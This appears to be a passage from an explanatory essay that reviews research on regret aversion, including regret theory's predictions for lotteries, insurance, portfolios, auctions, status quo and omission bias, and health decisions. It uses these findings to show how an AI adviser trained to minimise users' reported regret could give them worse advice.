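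Taking all the points together, Bleichrodt and colleagues estimated that Q grows as the difference raised to the power 1.89 in one set and 1.73 in the other. Doubling a difference multiplied its weight by about 3.7 or 3.3, close to the factor of 4 in the example Q(x) = x|x|. This is much better evidence for regret aversion than the early experiments. But the estimates exclude 12 of the 55 students in one set and 8 in the other, besides one more who hadn't understood the task, mostly because their answers to a separate check departed from the theory. The correlation between students' estimates in the two sets was also only 0.02, so an adviser could not have used a student's estimate from one set to predict how regret-averse that student would be in the other.

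Researchers have had trouble finding the circular preferences that regret theory predicts. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden observed some in 1991, but Bleichrodt and colleagues note that such studies needed ingenious designs and that others often found none. By 2015 Loomes treated regret as one of several influences on choice, alongside disappointment, similarity between options and the weighting of probabilities. He also thought the same person might choose differently when asked the same question again.

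### Lottery tickets and insurance

Does a regret-averse person play safe? Take a bet with a 10% chance of winning 90 and a 90% chance of losing 10. It is fair, since its average is zero. If utility is proportional to money and Q(x) = x|x|, the sum for accepting is

0.1 × 90² − 0.9 × 10² = 810 − 90 = +720,

so the person accepts. The mirror image, a 90% chance of winning 10 and a 10% chance of losing 90, gives −720, and the person refuses. An even chance of winning or losing the same amount gives zero, so they don't mind either way.

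The first bet is like buying a lottery ticket that costs 10 and pays 100 one time in ten. Its mirror image is like going without insurance, which saves a premium of 10 but leaves a 10% risk of losing 100. The same person therefore buys both the ticket and the insurance, and would pay up to 25 for either, although each is worth only 10 on average. Regret aversion makes this person cautious about rare disasters but willing to gamble on rare large gains.

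*Aversion to risk of regret and preference for positively skewed risks* (Gollier, 2020) reaches a similar result with a more general theory. (A positively skewed risk is one with a small chance of a large gain.) In this theory, a person's satisfaction depends on what they get and on the best they could have had, and a person averse to the risk of regret dislikes wide variation in their regret. Suppose a one-dollar ticket gives a one-in-a-million chance of a million dollars. Someone who buys it almost always regrets losing a dollar. Someone who refuses it almost always regrets nothing, but has a tiny chance of regretting $999,999. Buying the ticket therefore makes a person's regret less risky, even though it makes their wealth riskier.

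Which effect wins depends on the person. In the 2016 working version, Gollier shows that someone accepts a small fair bet if the chance of winning is below

1 − (aversion to payoff risk) / (2 × aversion to regret risk).

If the two aversions are equal, the limit is 50%. This matches the example with Q(x) = x|x|, where the person accepts the 10% bet, refuses the 90% bet and is indifferent to the 50% bet. If aversion to regret risk is twice as strong, the limit rises to 75%. If it is half as strong or less, the person never accepts.

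Rejoicing can have the opposite effect. Someone who takes a sure 95 over a 95% chance of 100 has a 5% chance of seeing the gamble pay nothing and enjoying a lucky escape. According to Gollier, people who seek that enjoyment will tend to choose the sure option, especially when the gamble is likely to succeed. This may help explain why the median participant in an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman valued that gamble at only 78. An AI adviser trained only to reduce regret would not be rewarded for lucky escapes, so it would lack this reason to recommend the safe option.

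Evidence on how regret aversion affects risk-taking is mixed. *How do anticipation and experience of regret affect financial decision-making?* reports a laboratory experiment in which more regret-averse people were more likely to choose a positively skewed lottery, as the theory predicts. *Regret theory and risk attitudes* (Somasundaram and Diecidue, 2017) tested whether regret-averse people seek risk when gains are unlikely and avoid it when gains are likely. Most participants were regret-averse, but they did not show this pattern.

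Behavior outside the laboratory doesn't settle the matter either. Racetrack bettors favor longshots, as regret theory would suggest, but this may be because they overestimate small chances. Gollier shows that these explanations are hard to tell apart, because a suitable mix of regret and rejoicing almost exactly reproduces the curve that Tversky and Kahneman used to describe how people misweight probabilities.

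### The pull toward the middle

In many financial decisions, people can choose a middle option, such as insuring part of a risk or putting part of their savings into shares. Regret aversion favors these middle options. Gollier credits this result to Michael Braun and Alexander Muermann (2004) for insurance and to Muermann, Olivia Mitchell and Jacqueline Volkman (2006) for portfolios.

Suppose a house faces a 10% risk of a loss of 100, and full insurance costs 10. If the owner leaves a fraction k of the risk uninsured and the loss occurs, she wishes she had bought full cover and her regret is 90k. If no loss occurs, she wishes she had bought none, and her regret is 10(1 − k). If large regrets count as their square, she wants to minimize

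0.1 × (90k)² + 0.9 × (10(1 − k))² = 810k² + 90(1 − k)².

Squared regret is lowest at k = 0.1, so she insures 90% of the risk. Someone who disliked only risk would insure all of it at this fair price. If full insurance cost 20, an owner who cared only about average cost would buy none, while one who minimized squared regret would still insure 64%.

Investing works the same way. Suppose shares are equally likely to gain or lose the same percentage, while cash keeps its value. A risk-averse investor who feels no regret holds only cash, because shares add risk without raising the average return. An investor who minimizes squared regret puts half of her money into shares, which limits her regret whether they rise or fall. Her choice is moderate, but it doesn't protect the status quo, because the same regret would lead someone who held only shares to sell half.

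The middle depends on which extremes are available. If a broker lets the investor borrow enough to hold shares worth twice her wealth, the regret-minimizing holding rises from half her wealth to all of it. Gollier proves more generally that people averse to risk in both regret and rejoicing choose to invest more when either the lowest or the highest permitted holding is raised. An adviser could therefore make such a client take more risk by adding a riskier portfolio to the options.

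*Individual decisions under risk, risk sharing and asset prices with regret* (Gollier and Salanié, 2006) finds that regret also shifts portfolios toward assets that do especially well in unlikely states of the world. An investor who holds some of these assets avoids the largest regret, which would come from missing a rare boom entirely.

Unlike the investor, the worker can't split her choice by accepting half a job, although she might ask her present firm for a year's leave and try the new one. Share prices are public, so the investor can see what the portfolio she rejected would have earned. The worker may never learn how the job she turned down would have gone, yet every calculation in this theory counts that outcome as if she will.

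## People regret only the losses they can see

Feedback is one-sided when a person learns how the rejected option would have turned out only if they chose the risky one. For example, a worker who takes a new job can compare it with the one she left, but a worker who turns it down may never learn how it would have gone.

### The job offer when nobody reports back

Suppose people feel no regret about losses they never discover. If the worker stays and never learns how the move would have gone, her expected regret falls from 18 to 0, while the expected regret of moving is still 4. An adviser that minimizes her regret tells her to stay, although moving is better by 14 units on average.

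Some people who stay do find out. If the worker has a chance q of learning how the move would have gone, staying has an expected regret of 18q. Staying then has less regret than moving whenever 18q is below 4, which means whenever q is below about 0.22. For any choice between a sure option and a gamble, the threshold is

q = (chance of failure × size of loss) / (chance of success × size of gain).

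If the possible gain were 60 instead of 30, the threshold would fall to 0.11. A very good missed opportunity can therefore show up in the regrets even if people rarely discover that they missed it.

The threshold also depends on how the adviser adds up regrets. If it counts them and ignores their size, it recommends staying whenever 0.6q is below 0.4, which means whenever less than two-thirds of stayers would find out what they missed. If it squares each regret, as in Q(x) = x|x|, the threshold falls to 40/540, or about 0.07.

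### Experiments that vary what people will learn

Psychologists can test whether hidden outcomes matter by holding the options fixed and changing only what people expect to find out. In *Consequences of regret aversion* (1996), Zeelenberg, Beattie and colleagues had people choose between a riskier and a safer gamble. Everyone expected to see the result of the gamble they chose. Some also expected to see the riskier gamble's result even if they chose the safer one, and others expected the reverse.

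If the riskier gamble's result will be shown either way, someone who picks the safer gamble may discover that they missed a bigger win. Picking the riskier gamble avoids this, because the safer gamble's result then stays hidden. Participants leaned toward whichever gamble's result they expected to see regardless of their choice. An ordinary dislike of risk can't explain this pattern, since it would push people toward the safer gamble whichever result they expected to see. Inman and Zeelenberg found the same pattern in consumer choices.

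*Consequences of Regret Aversion 2* (Zeelenberg and Beattie, 1997) extended the work on gambles to investments and the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and both get nothing if the other refuses. Expecting to learn what the rejected option would have brought could again make people take more risk. A third experiment measured regret after the decision and found that actual feedback about the rejected option changed how much regret people felt and what they chose next. This experiment is closer to premise 1 than the others because a company surveying its users would record what they feel afterward, while most of the experiments measure what people choose before they learn the outcome.

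The Dutch postcode lottery is the best-known case outside the laboratory. The organizers draw a postcode, and every ticket holder who lives there wins. Residents who didn't buy a ticket learn that they would have won. In an ordinary lottery, someone who doesn't play has no number to check. Zeelenberg and Pieters (2004) argue in *Consequences of regret aversion in real life* that this difference gives people a reason to play the postcode lottery that they don't have for an ordinary one.

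The earlier result that regret aversion favors lottery tickets depends on non-players finding out when they would have won. The ticket in that example costs one dollar and has a one-in-a-million chance of paying a million dollars. Someone who refuses it and would find out about a missed win has an expected regret of about a dollar, the same as a buyer. If regrets are squared to give large ones more weight, the refuser's expected regret is about a million times the buyer's. If the refuser would never find out, their expected regret is zero.

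Regret may not fully explain why people play the postcode lottery, though. A non-player whose postcode wins also sees the neighbors get rich, so some people may also buy tickets to avoid envying them.

*Feedback-induced attitudinal changes in risk preferences* (Nasioulas, Potier and colleagues, 2026) reports seven experiments with 540 participants that complicate this account. Participants mostly chose between a sure number of points and a gamble that paid 40 or 60 points with a probability of 10%, 50% or 90%. Each choice came up ten times in a row. In some blocks of ten, participants saw no results. In others, they saw the result of the option they had chosen or the results of both options, depending on the experiment.

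In the experiment where participants were told before each block whether they would see results, the odds of choosing the gamble roughly doubled when they would see only the chosen option's result, compared with seeing none. Someone trying to avoid regret should instead gamble less, because the sure option's value is known in advance and the gamble's result appears only to those who take it. The shift appeared on the first trial, before anyone had learned from results. Nasioulas and colleagues attribute it to curiosity, since taking the gamble was the only way to find out its result.

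The odds of gambling still rose by a similar amount when participants saw the results of both options, even though they no longer had to gamble to satisfy their curiosity. This fits anticipated regret, because people who chose the sure option would now find out if they had missed a win. But the effect grew with the gamble's chance of success and was close to zero when that chance was 10%. If the same held for larger prizes, fear of missing a win would give people little reason to buy lottery tickets.

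Curiosity about a few points is easy to satisfy, but few people would change careers just to see what happens. Curiosity also doesn't help an adviser that learns from reported regret, because a curious person who moves and does badly may still report regret, while one who stays and remains curious has nothing definite to report.

### What losing bidders find out

Auctions show how feedback might change a decision with money at stake. In a first-price sealed-bid auction, each person submits one secret bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays what they bid. Suppose someone would pay up to $1,000 for an object, bids $900 and loses. If they learn that the winning bid was $901, they know they could have won at a profit, but if they learn only that they lost, the winning bid may have been more than $1,000.

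In *Auctions with Anticipated Regret*, Filiz and Ozbay (2006) ran such auctions with 96 students at New York University, who each took part once in a group of four. Each student got a list of ten possible values for a fictitious object, each drawn at random between 0 and 100, and wrote a bid for each value. Only one value and its bid then counted. Before bidding, 36 students heard that losers would learn the winning bid, 32 heard that the winner would learn the second-highest bid, and 28 heard that they would learn only whether they had won.

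In the standard theory, a bidder who doesn't mind risk bids 75% of the object's value in an auction like this. Students who expected no further information bid about 79%. Bids were about 87% among those who would learn the winning bid if they lost. For an object worth 80, that is a bid of 69.6 instead of the theoretical 60, which cuts the winner's profit from 20 to 10.4. Filiz and Ozbay calculate that people would bid this way if discovering a missed profit of one dollar hurt as much as losing $1.23.

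Winners can also regret overpaying if they learn that the second-highest bid was far lower. The theory predicts that students who expect this feedback will bid less, but they bid about 77%, statistically no different from the group without feedback. They also expected little regret, rating it 2.69 on average on a scale from 1 to 9, against 6.19 among students who might learn that they had lost to a bid they could have afforded. Evidently, telling people that they will get feedback isn't enough to change their choices unless they also expect the news to bother them.

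The main result has not held up well. *Does feedback really matter in one-shot first-price auctions?* (Katuščák, Michelucci and Zajíček, 2015) tested 624 students in Prague with four versions of the auction. Some participants faced a computer, others faced one or three human opponents, and 96 took part in a close copy of the New York procedure. In that copy, bids averaged 79.2% of value without feedback and 81.1% when losers would learn the winning bid. This gap of 1.9 percentage points was well within chance, while the New York gap, calculated the same way, was 8.6 points. The copy had a 73% chance of detecting an effect as large as New York's, and would have had about a 95% chance if its bids had been as consistent. The other versions showed no effect on average bids either.

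The two groups of students could differ in some way that matters, but the larger study deserves more weight. It found no effect, so it is doubtful that people facing an unfamiliar auction anticipate regret enough to change their bids. But Katuščák and colleagues note that after several rounds of a repeated auction, losers who see the winning bid tend to bid more, and winners who see how much they overpaid tend to bid less. People may have to feel these regrets before they learn to expect them, or they may just be learning what others bid.

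The weak result in one-shot auctions matters less for an AI trained on after-the-fact reports than for a theory of bidding. Users don't need to foresee their regret, because the company asks about it afterward, when they may or may not know what they missed.

### Which option hides its rival

These experiments don't support a general link between regret and caution. Regret aversion favors an option when choosing it leaves the outcome of the alternative unknown. This is often the cautious option, because someone who turns down a gamble may never learn how it would have ended, while someone who turns down a sure thing knows what it was worth. The advantage comes from certainty, so the status quo has it only when people who give it up know what keeping it would have brought.

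The worker's present job could instead be the uncertain one. If she stays, she has an even chance of a promotion worth 20 units, and otherwise she gets 0. The other firm offers a predictable job worth 5. Staying is worth 10 on average, so she should stay. If she stays and misses the promotion, she knows that she gave up 5, which makes her expected regret 2.5. If she leaves, she never learns whether she would have been promoted, so her visible regret is 0. An adviser that minimized visible regret would tell her to resign, even if almost everyone at her firm stays until retirement. This advice favors the unusual option and leaves her 5 units worse off on average.

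Van de Ven and Zeelenberg (2011), in *Regret aversion and the reluctance to exchange lottery tickets*, weakened people's preference for the status quo in a similar way. Many people refuse to swap one lottery ticket for another, even when both have the same chance of winning and swapping earns a bonus. If they swapped and saw their old number win, they might regret it. More participants swapped when their ticket came in a sealed envelope, so that they couldn't tell which number they were giving up. More also swapped in a second experiment that made it easier to regret keeping the ticket. In both experiments, changes in anticipated regret statistically accounted for part of the changes in choice.

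What a person will learn can also affect how others treat them. *Regret in Games* (Battigalli, Dufwenberg and Lin, 2026) describes Bob, who has a job offer from an agency and asks for more time to look elsewhere. The chance that a better job exists is between 75% and 86%. If the agency refuses the extension, Bob has to accept or reject its offer without knowing whether there is a better one.

Suppose Bob has a friend elsewhere who will tell him afterward whether he could have had the better job. If he cares enough about avoiding regret, he would reject the agency's offer. The agency expects this and gives him more time, because it would rather wait than lose him. If Bob has no such friend, he can accept without learning what he missed, so the agency refuses to give him more time and he accepts. His ignorance spares him some regret but weakens his bargaining position. A person who disliked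 risk rather than regret would behave the same way with or without the friend.

### Regretting an outcome one can only imagine

The calculation that gave the stayers no regret assumed that an unseen loss doesn't hurt. But the worker can lie awake wondering how the other job would have gone. She knows it had a 60% chance of success, so she can suspect that she made a mistake without hearing from the other firm.

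How much this changes the advice depends on what the worker imagines. Battigalli and colleagues assume that people who can't see the other outcome compare what they got with what they believe they would have got on average. Moving was worth 14 on average, so if the worker stays and learns nothing, her regret is 14. That is less than the 18 she would expect if she were going to find out, but still more than the expected regret of 4 from moving. She might instead picture both results and feel the average of the regrets they would cause, which is 0.6 × 30 = 18. Feedback would then make no difference. Similarly, Katuščák and colleagues point out that feedback can't change equilibrium bids in auctions if bidders' preferences don't change with the feedback they expect.

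| What happens if the worker stays | Expected regret from staying, when the move has a 60% chance of success | Chance of success above which moving means less regret |
|---|---|---|
| She learns how the move would have gone | 18 | 25% |
| She doesn't learn, but feels the average of the possible regrets | 18 | 25% |
| She doesn't learn, and compares her life with the average result of moving | 14 | 40% |
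| She doesn't learn and doesn't wonder | 0 | None short of certainty |

Moving is better on average once its chance of success exceeds 25%. If she compares her life with the average result, minimizing regret gives the wrong answer only between 25% and 40%. At 30%, for example, moving is worth 2 units on average, but its expected regret is 7, compared with 2 for staying. The mistake is small, since she never loses more than 6 units on average. If she doesn't wonder at all, an adviser minimizing her regret would keep her in her old job even when the new one was 99% sure to be better.

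The ratings that Filiz and Ozbay collected suggest that people fall somewhere between these cases. Students who would learn nothing about the other bids still expected some regret if they lost. Their average rating was 3.89, a little over half as far above the bottom of the scale as the 6.19 in the group that would learn the winning bid. Points on a rating scale aren't units of welfare, but in the job example even a smaller fraction would be enough to favor moving. If the worker who stayed felt just a quarter of the regret that full knowledge would bring, her expected regret would be 4.5, still more than if she moved.

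But the students were rating an auction they had just bid in, while the company's survey arrives a year after the decision. By then, a worker who took a bad job still experiences it every day, while one who turned down an offer may rarely think about it. In *Anticipated regret, expected feedback and behavioral decision making*, Zeelenberg reviews such studies and concludes that regret after a decision depends largely on knowing how the rejected alternatives turned out. The evidence for premise 1 is weakest on how far imagination makes up for that knowledge over a year or more, and the answer probably differs between a house sale and a declined marriage proposal.

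People can never find out how some of the options they rejected would have turned out. Battigalli and colleagues contrast the stock market, where an investor who stayed out can look up what the shares did, with a casino, where someone who went home will never know whether their bet would have won. A job offer falls between the two. If a worker turns down a post and a colleague takes it and thrives, the worker learns that the firm was sound, but not whether she would have got on as well with the new boss.

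She can at least wonder about the offer, because she knows it existed. If she had relied on an assistant that left it out of her list of options, she wouldn't have known there was anything to wonder about.

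## Staying put, doing nothing and following convention

Even if the worker learns exactly how the other job would have gone, she may regret a bad result less if she stayed than if she switched. Premise 2 of the argument for a tilt is that people regret equally bad outcomes more after a change, an act or an unusual choice.

The best-known evidence comes from a story that Kahneman and Tversky wrote in 1982. *The Inaction Effect in the Psychology of Regret* (Zeelenberg, van den Bos and colleagues, 2002) starts from this story. In the story, Paul owns shares in company A. He considered switching to company B but decided against it. George owned shares in company B and switched to company A. Both now learn that they would be $1,200 better off with company B. More than nine in ten readers thought George would feel more regret.

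The two men hold the same shares and missed the same sum. But George acted, his act changed his investment, and it may have been unusual, since many investors leave their shares alone. The story doesn't show which of these explains his extra regret, and an AI adviser's recommendations could depend on the answer. Suppose a worker's contract ends in June unless she signs a renewal. If people mainly regret acts, an adviser that minimizes regret will tell her to let the contract lapse. If they mainly regret changes, it will tell her to sign. If they mainly regret unusual choices, its advice will depend on what others in her trade do.

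Readers also saw Paul and George side by side, whereas a company surveys each user only about their own decision. *Regret in Repeat Purchase versus Switching Decisions* (Inman and Zeelenberg, 2002) cites N'gbala and Branscombe (1997), who reported that the asymmetry between acts and omissions disappeared when each participant judged only one case.

### Keeping what one has

In 1988, William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser named status quo bias, the tendency to stick with a current or earlier decision, for example by reelecting an incumbent or staying in the same job. In one of their experiments, participants imagined inheriting money and chose how to invest it. They were more likely to choose an investment when they read that much of the money was already in it. Xiao, Lam and colleagues repeated four of the original scenarios and found the bias in three.

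People may also favor the status quo when they advise others. In a 1995 study by Schweitzer, university staff advised a friend on how much to pay into a flexible spending account, which holds untaxed money for expenses such as medical bills. Some read that the current contribution was $600 a year, and others read that it was $1,000. Both groups were much more likely to recommend the current amount than a different one.

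Neither result shows that people stay put to avoid regret. They can have many other reasons, as Dutch health insurance illustrates. In 2014, adults could agree to pay up to €500 more of their own medical costs in return for a lower premium, and those who chose the full €500 saved €240 on average. *Potential determinants of deductible uptake in health insurance* (van Winssen, van Kleef and van de Ven, 2015) reports that the €500 option would have left 48% of the insured better off that year, but only 11% took any such offer. For almost 20%, it would have left them better off in each of the five preceding years. The paper discusses six possible explanations, including dislike of risk, uncertainty about the odds, a lack of cash to cover a large bill and a bias toward omissions. How much that bias contributes can't be determined from the insurance figures.

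Inman and Zeelenberg had 240 business students imagine flying with an airline, buying a backpack and staying at a hotel. Each student read one version of each story. The first experience with the brand was good, bad or not described. The student then either chose the same brand again or switched, and the second experience was always bad. Both choices involved a purchase, so any difference in regret between them had to come from changing brands rather than from acting. The students rated their regret on a ten-point scale.

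| First experience with the brand | Average regret after choosing it again | Average regret after switching |
|---|---|---|
| Not mentioned | 6.56 | 7.50 |
| Good | 6.77 | 7.56 |
| Bad | 8.09 | 5.80 |

Switching led to more regret than staying unless the first experience was bad. In that case staying led to more regret, and by a wider margin. A second study varied how long the customer had used the brand. When students read nothing about the latest experience with it, switching led to 1.69 points more regret than staying after a long history and 0.63 points more after a short one. When the latest experience was bad, staying led to more regret, by 0.95 points after a long history and 2.15 after a short one.

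Han, Quadflieg and Ludwig (2023), in *Decision avoidance and post-decision regret*, combined 59 comparisons from 13 papers, including this study. They expressed each difference in regret in standard deviations (g) so that ratings on different scales could be compared. In the 33 comparisons that concerned the status quo, people who kept it had less regret than people who changed it (g = −0.45, 95% confidence interval −0.74 to −0.17). If ratings in both groups follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who made the change will have more regret than a randomly chosen person who didn't about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

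When the same choice had gone badly before, people regretted sticking with it much more than changing (g = 1.40). This estimate comes from only four comparisons, but its confidence interval (0.81 to 1.98) is well above zero. When the earlier result was good, people regretted sticking with the choice less than changing (g = −1.04, also from four comparisons), but this effect didn't differ reliably from the one in studies with a neutral earlier result or none.

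Selective publication may have inflated the main status quo result. If journals tend to reject small studies that find no effect, the small studies they do publish will show larger effects than the large studies. Egger's test found this pattern across all 59 comparisons (p = 0.038). For the status quo comparisons alone, the result was in the same direction but not statistically significant (p = 0.095). Han and colleagues interpret this as little evidence of bias, but with 33 comparisons the test can easily miss real bias, so the true difference may well be smaller than 0.45. About 30% of all the effects also fell outside the range that should have contained 99% of them. This could be because extreme results were easier to publish or because the effect varies greatly between situations.

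Participants in studies of this kind usually imagine a decision or judge a fictional person's regret, but those in Nicolle and colleagues (2011) made real mistakes. As NEJM Clinician describes the experiment, 17 young adults judged whether balls on a virtual tennis court were in or out, and earned money for correct answers. They pressed one of two keys and kept a finger on it until the next trial, so their previous answer became the status quo. They tended to repeat that answer, and they felt more regret when they wrongly changed it than when they wrongly kept it.

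Brain scans showed more activity in the anterior insula and the medial prefrontal cortex after people wrongly abandoned the status quo. A similar pattern predicted that a participant would accept the status quo on the next trial. This connects regret after one choice with caution in the next, which most studies don't attempt. But the sample is very small, and keeping a finger on a key is a much weaker status quo than keeping a job or a home.

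### Doing nothing

Much of the research on omissions concerns vaccines. In 1990, Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron described a disease that kills 10 in every 10,000 unvaccinated children, and a vaccine that prevents the disease but has side effects that kill some children. Participants decided whether they would vaccinate their own child if the vaccine killed 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 10 in 10,000. Many refused vaccines that killed fewer than 10, even though refusing left the child more likely to die. Psychologists call this omission bias, the tendency to treat harm from an act as worse than equal harm from an omission. One explanation is that parents expect to feel more regret about a death they caused by acting.

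*No evidence that omission and confirmation biases affect the perception and recall* (Jiménez, Mesoudi and Tehrani, 2020) reports that people's answers to such questions also predict whether they vaccinate in real life. But Terry Connolly and Jochen Reb objected in 2003 that the questions require complicated trade-offs between probabilities and harms. They instead asked people how serious the same symptoms would be if caused by the vaccine and if caused by the disease. About 60% of participants rated them equally serious, and only 8% rated the vaccine's side effects as worse. A later study with more specific symptoms came closer to finding an omission bias. For 9 of 13 symptoms, more people put the symptom in a milder category when the disease caused it than when the vaccine did.

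Jiménez and colleagues tried to resolve this with 202 women, who each imagined having a one-year-old child. Some read that they had vaccinated the child, who then suffered side effects, while others read that they had not and the child caught the disease. The women rated 24 symptoms as equally severe in both cases and remembered them equally well. Severity ratings don't measure regret directly, but 53 other people had rated how strongly the two stories evoked regret and other emotions, and those ratings didn't differ either. With so few raters, only a large difference would have been easy to detect.

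In 1992, Ritov and Baron tried to separate omissions from the status quo. In one of their five scenarios, an airline asks a man to change flights "for bureaucratic reasons." He doesn't object, so his flight changes without his doing anything. The plane crashes and he is injured. Across the five scenarios, participants expected more regret when a person had acted, whether the act changed the status quo or preserved it.

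This is the most direct evidence that acting itself adds to regret. Inman and Zeelenberg replied that the airline's request gave the man a reason to change, though a poor one, which could explain why people expected him to feel less regret. The change was also someone else's idea, so he may have blamed the airline instead of himself.

The combined evidence doesn't show that people generally regret omissions less than acts. In the analysis by Han and colleagues, people regretted omissions slightly more, but the difference was close to zero (g = 0.11, with an interval from −0.22 to 0.43). The interval allows for a moderate effect in either direction. The data are also limited. Han and colleagues put the number of omission comparisons at 13 in one place and 20 in another, and seven come from a single paper. Three more papers, whose results they couldn't include in the calculation, all reported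 more regret after omissions.

The story of Paul and George need not contradict this. Feldman and Albarracín, in *Norm theory and the action-effect*, describe its result as one of the most widely cited and replicated in research on regret. But in the standard version, the man who acts also abandons an earlier decision, so successful replications are at least as much evidence of a pull toward the status quo as of a pull toward doing nothing.

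Surveys of people's own regrets don't test whether acting makes the same result more painful, because the acts and omissions people regret most may not have led to equally bad results. *A very public replication of the temporal pattern to people's regrets*, for example, reports that 58% of respondents were more troubled by their most regrettable act of the past few days than by their most regrettable omission, although the split over a lifetime was nearly even.

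People also expect more pleasure, and perhaps pride, from succeeding by acting than by not acting, according to earlier work reviewed in *Are actions better than inactions* (Sunderrajan, 2021). An adviser trained only to prevent regret would learn about any extra pain when an act fails, but not about the extra pleasure when it succeeds.

### The choice that is easiest to justify

Kahneman and Dale Miller offered a broader explanation in 1986, called norm theory. People react more strongly to a bad result when they can easily imagine a different one. This is easiest when the cause was unusual, because they can mentally replace it with what usually happens. In one of their stories, a man who almost never picks up hitchhikers gives someone a ride and is robbed. The same thing happens to a man who often picks up hitchhikers. Most readers expect the first man to feel more regret. Both men acted,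 so the difference must come from their habits. *The impact of past behaviour normality on regret* reports successful replications of this story and a similar one about a car accident, in studies with 684 participants.

Feldman (2019) separates three meanings of "normal": what a person has usually done before, what people expect in a situation, and what social norms favor. Feldman and Albarracín studied social norms using stories in which the norm was either to act or to do nothing. Participants attributed more regret to the person who acted when the norm was to do nothing, but this difference shrank or reversed when the norm was to act.

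Zeelenberg and colleagues varied whether there was a good reason to act. They asked 165 Dutch students to compare two soccer coaches whose teams had both lost 3–0, one after fielding three new players and the other after keeping his team unchanged, and say which coach would feel more regret. When the students read nothing about the previous match, 41 of 55 chose the coach who had made changes. When they read that both teams had won it 4–0, 50 of 55 did. But when they read that both teams had lost it 4–0, 37 of 55 chose the coach who had changed nothing.

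*Regret Aversion in Reason-Based Choice* (Connolly and Reb, 2011) summarizes a theory that Connolly and Zeelenberg built around such reversals. The theory divides regret into two parts. One depends on how the result compares with a reference point, such as what the other option would have given. The other is self-blame, which depends on whether the person thinks the decision was justified. A coach who has just lost 4–0 has a good reason to change his team, so he blames himself less if the change fails. The theory also explains why readers reverse their judgment of the two investors when they learn that the men are entrepreneurs, whom people expect to act.

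Deciding carefully can reduce expected regret whichever option a person chooses. Reb and Connolly asked people about mothers whose decisions on vaccinating their babies had turned out badly. People expected mothers who had thought carefully, gathered information and consulted several doctors to feel less regret than those who had decided casually. If the same is true of careers, a worker who talks to the new firm's staff before she moves should have less to blame herself for if the job disappoints her.

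Itamar Simonson showed in 1992 that the wish to avoid regret can favor a conventional choice. When he asked people to imagine how they would feel if they chose wrongly, they became more likely to choose an expensive, well-known brand over a cheaper, less familiar one. They also became more likely to buy something in a current sale instead of waiting for a better one, so in this case anticipating regret favored acting over doing nothing.

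But thinking about regret can make people decide more carefully, not just follow the crowd. Connolly, Reb and Kausel studied the decoy effect, in which adding an option that is clearly worse than one of the others makes that other option more popular. Asking participants to think about how they would regret an unsatisfying job eliminated the effect when they chose between job offers. Telling them they might have to explain their choice to other people did not, and in one task it made the effect stronger. Participants in another of Reb's studies gathered more information, took longer and made better decisions after thinking about regret.

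A tendency to favor justifiable choices therefore helps the conventional option most when "everyone does it" is the best reason a person has. It could lead the worker to stay because most of her colleagues stay, or to move because she has compared the two jobs closely. An adviser that already recommends moving might reduce her regret by giving her good reasons for it.

Conventions can also favor action. In 2007, Michael Bar-Eli and colleagues studied 286 penalty kicks in professional soccer. The goalkeepers dived to one side for 268 and stayed in the middle for 18. They stopped a third of the kicks when they stayed and about 13% when they dived. Bar-Eli and colleagues suggest that diving is the norm, so a goalkeeper feels worse about conceding a goal after standing still. A goalkeeper minimizing regret would then dive, whether or not staying put stops more kicks. Eighteen kicks are too few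 to estimate precisely how well staying works, and players would surely aim at the corners more often if goalkeepers stopped diving.

Something similar may happen in medicine, where the usual response to a worry is to order a test or prescribe a drug. *Changing behaviour 'more or less'* suggests that clinicians may expect to regret harm from withholding unnecessary care more than harm from providing care. Patients face similar pressure. Brewer, DeFrank and Gilkey (2016), in *Anticipated Regret and Health Behavior*, cite the common belief that cancer screening is "almost always a good idea." The screening studies they reviewed measured anticipated regret only about missing a test, not about having one. Yet screening can lead to surgery for a growth that would never have caused harm, and the patient cannot know this. An AI that learned from such regrets would recommend too many tests.

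### Asking people whether they would regret not acting

Brewer and colleagues combined 81 studies of health behavior with 45,618 participants. The more people expected to regret not doing something, such as getting vaccinated or exercising, the more likely they were to do it (a correlation of 0.29, where 0 means no link and 1 or −1 means a perfect one). The more they expected to regret doing something, the less likely they were to do it (−0.28). Expected regret was more strongly linked to what people intended to do, with correlations of 0.52 for regret over not acting and −0.45 for regret over acting. In both cases, the link was no stronger for regret over acting than for regret over not acting, though one would expect it to be if people were especially anxious to avoid regretting an act.

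Ten of the studies, all about vaccination, asked the same people how much they would regret vaccinating and how much they would regret not vaccinating. In nine of them, people expected to regret not vaccinating more, and the average difference was large, at 1.11 standard deviations. This doesn't show that omissions generally cause more regret. People may think that the disease is worse than the side effects, and doctors recommend vaccination, so declining it is harder to justify if things go wrong.

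Correlations also don't establish that expecting regret changes what people do, since someone who already plans to get vaccinated may say they would regret skipping it. Experiments can test whether it does by asking only some people about regret, and the results are mixed.

O'Carroll, Ferguson and colleagues (2012), in *Increasing organ donation via anticipated regret (INORDAR)*, describe one of the most encouraging studies of asking people about regret. Sandberg and Conner invited women for cervical screening and sent some of them a questionnaire. Attendance was 21% in the control group, 44% among women who completed a questionnaire about their attitudes, and 65% among those whose questionnaire also asked whether they would regret not attending. Women who return questionnaires are probably already keener on screening, so the gap between 44% and 65% is more informative than either group's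 gap with the control group.

The results for blood donation are weaker. In a trial with 4,672 people, those who received a questionnaire with questions about regret registered at blood drives 8.6% more often over six months than those who received no questionnaire. But the questionnaire as a whole, rather than the questions about regret, could have caused the increase. In a second trial with 4,391 new donors, adding questions about regret made no difference.

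O'Carroll and colleagues then planned a much larger test of organ donation, with 14,520 adults in Scotland. One group would receive only a letter, a registration form and a few questions about themselves. A second would also answer questions about their feelings toward donation, such as disgust or a superstitious fear that signing up might cause their death. A third would answer further questions about their attitudes. The fourth would get all of these plus two questions about whether they would regret not registering. The researchers would check the national donor register six months later rather than rely on people's own reports.

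The result, which O'Carroll and colleagues published in 2016, was the opposite of what they had hoped. Among people who weren't already donors, 4.5% of those asked about regret registered, compared with 6.4% of those asked nothing about donation. The group asked about regret also answered all the other questions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of regret. Still, the trial doesn't show that asking about regret reliably gets people to act. The questions about disgust and bad luck may have put people off. A later trial, *Circumventing the “Ick” Factor*, tested the effect of leaving such questions out.

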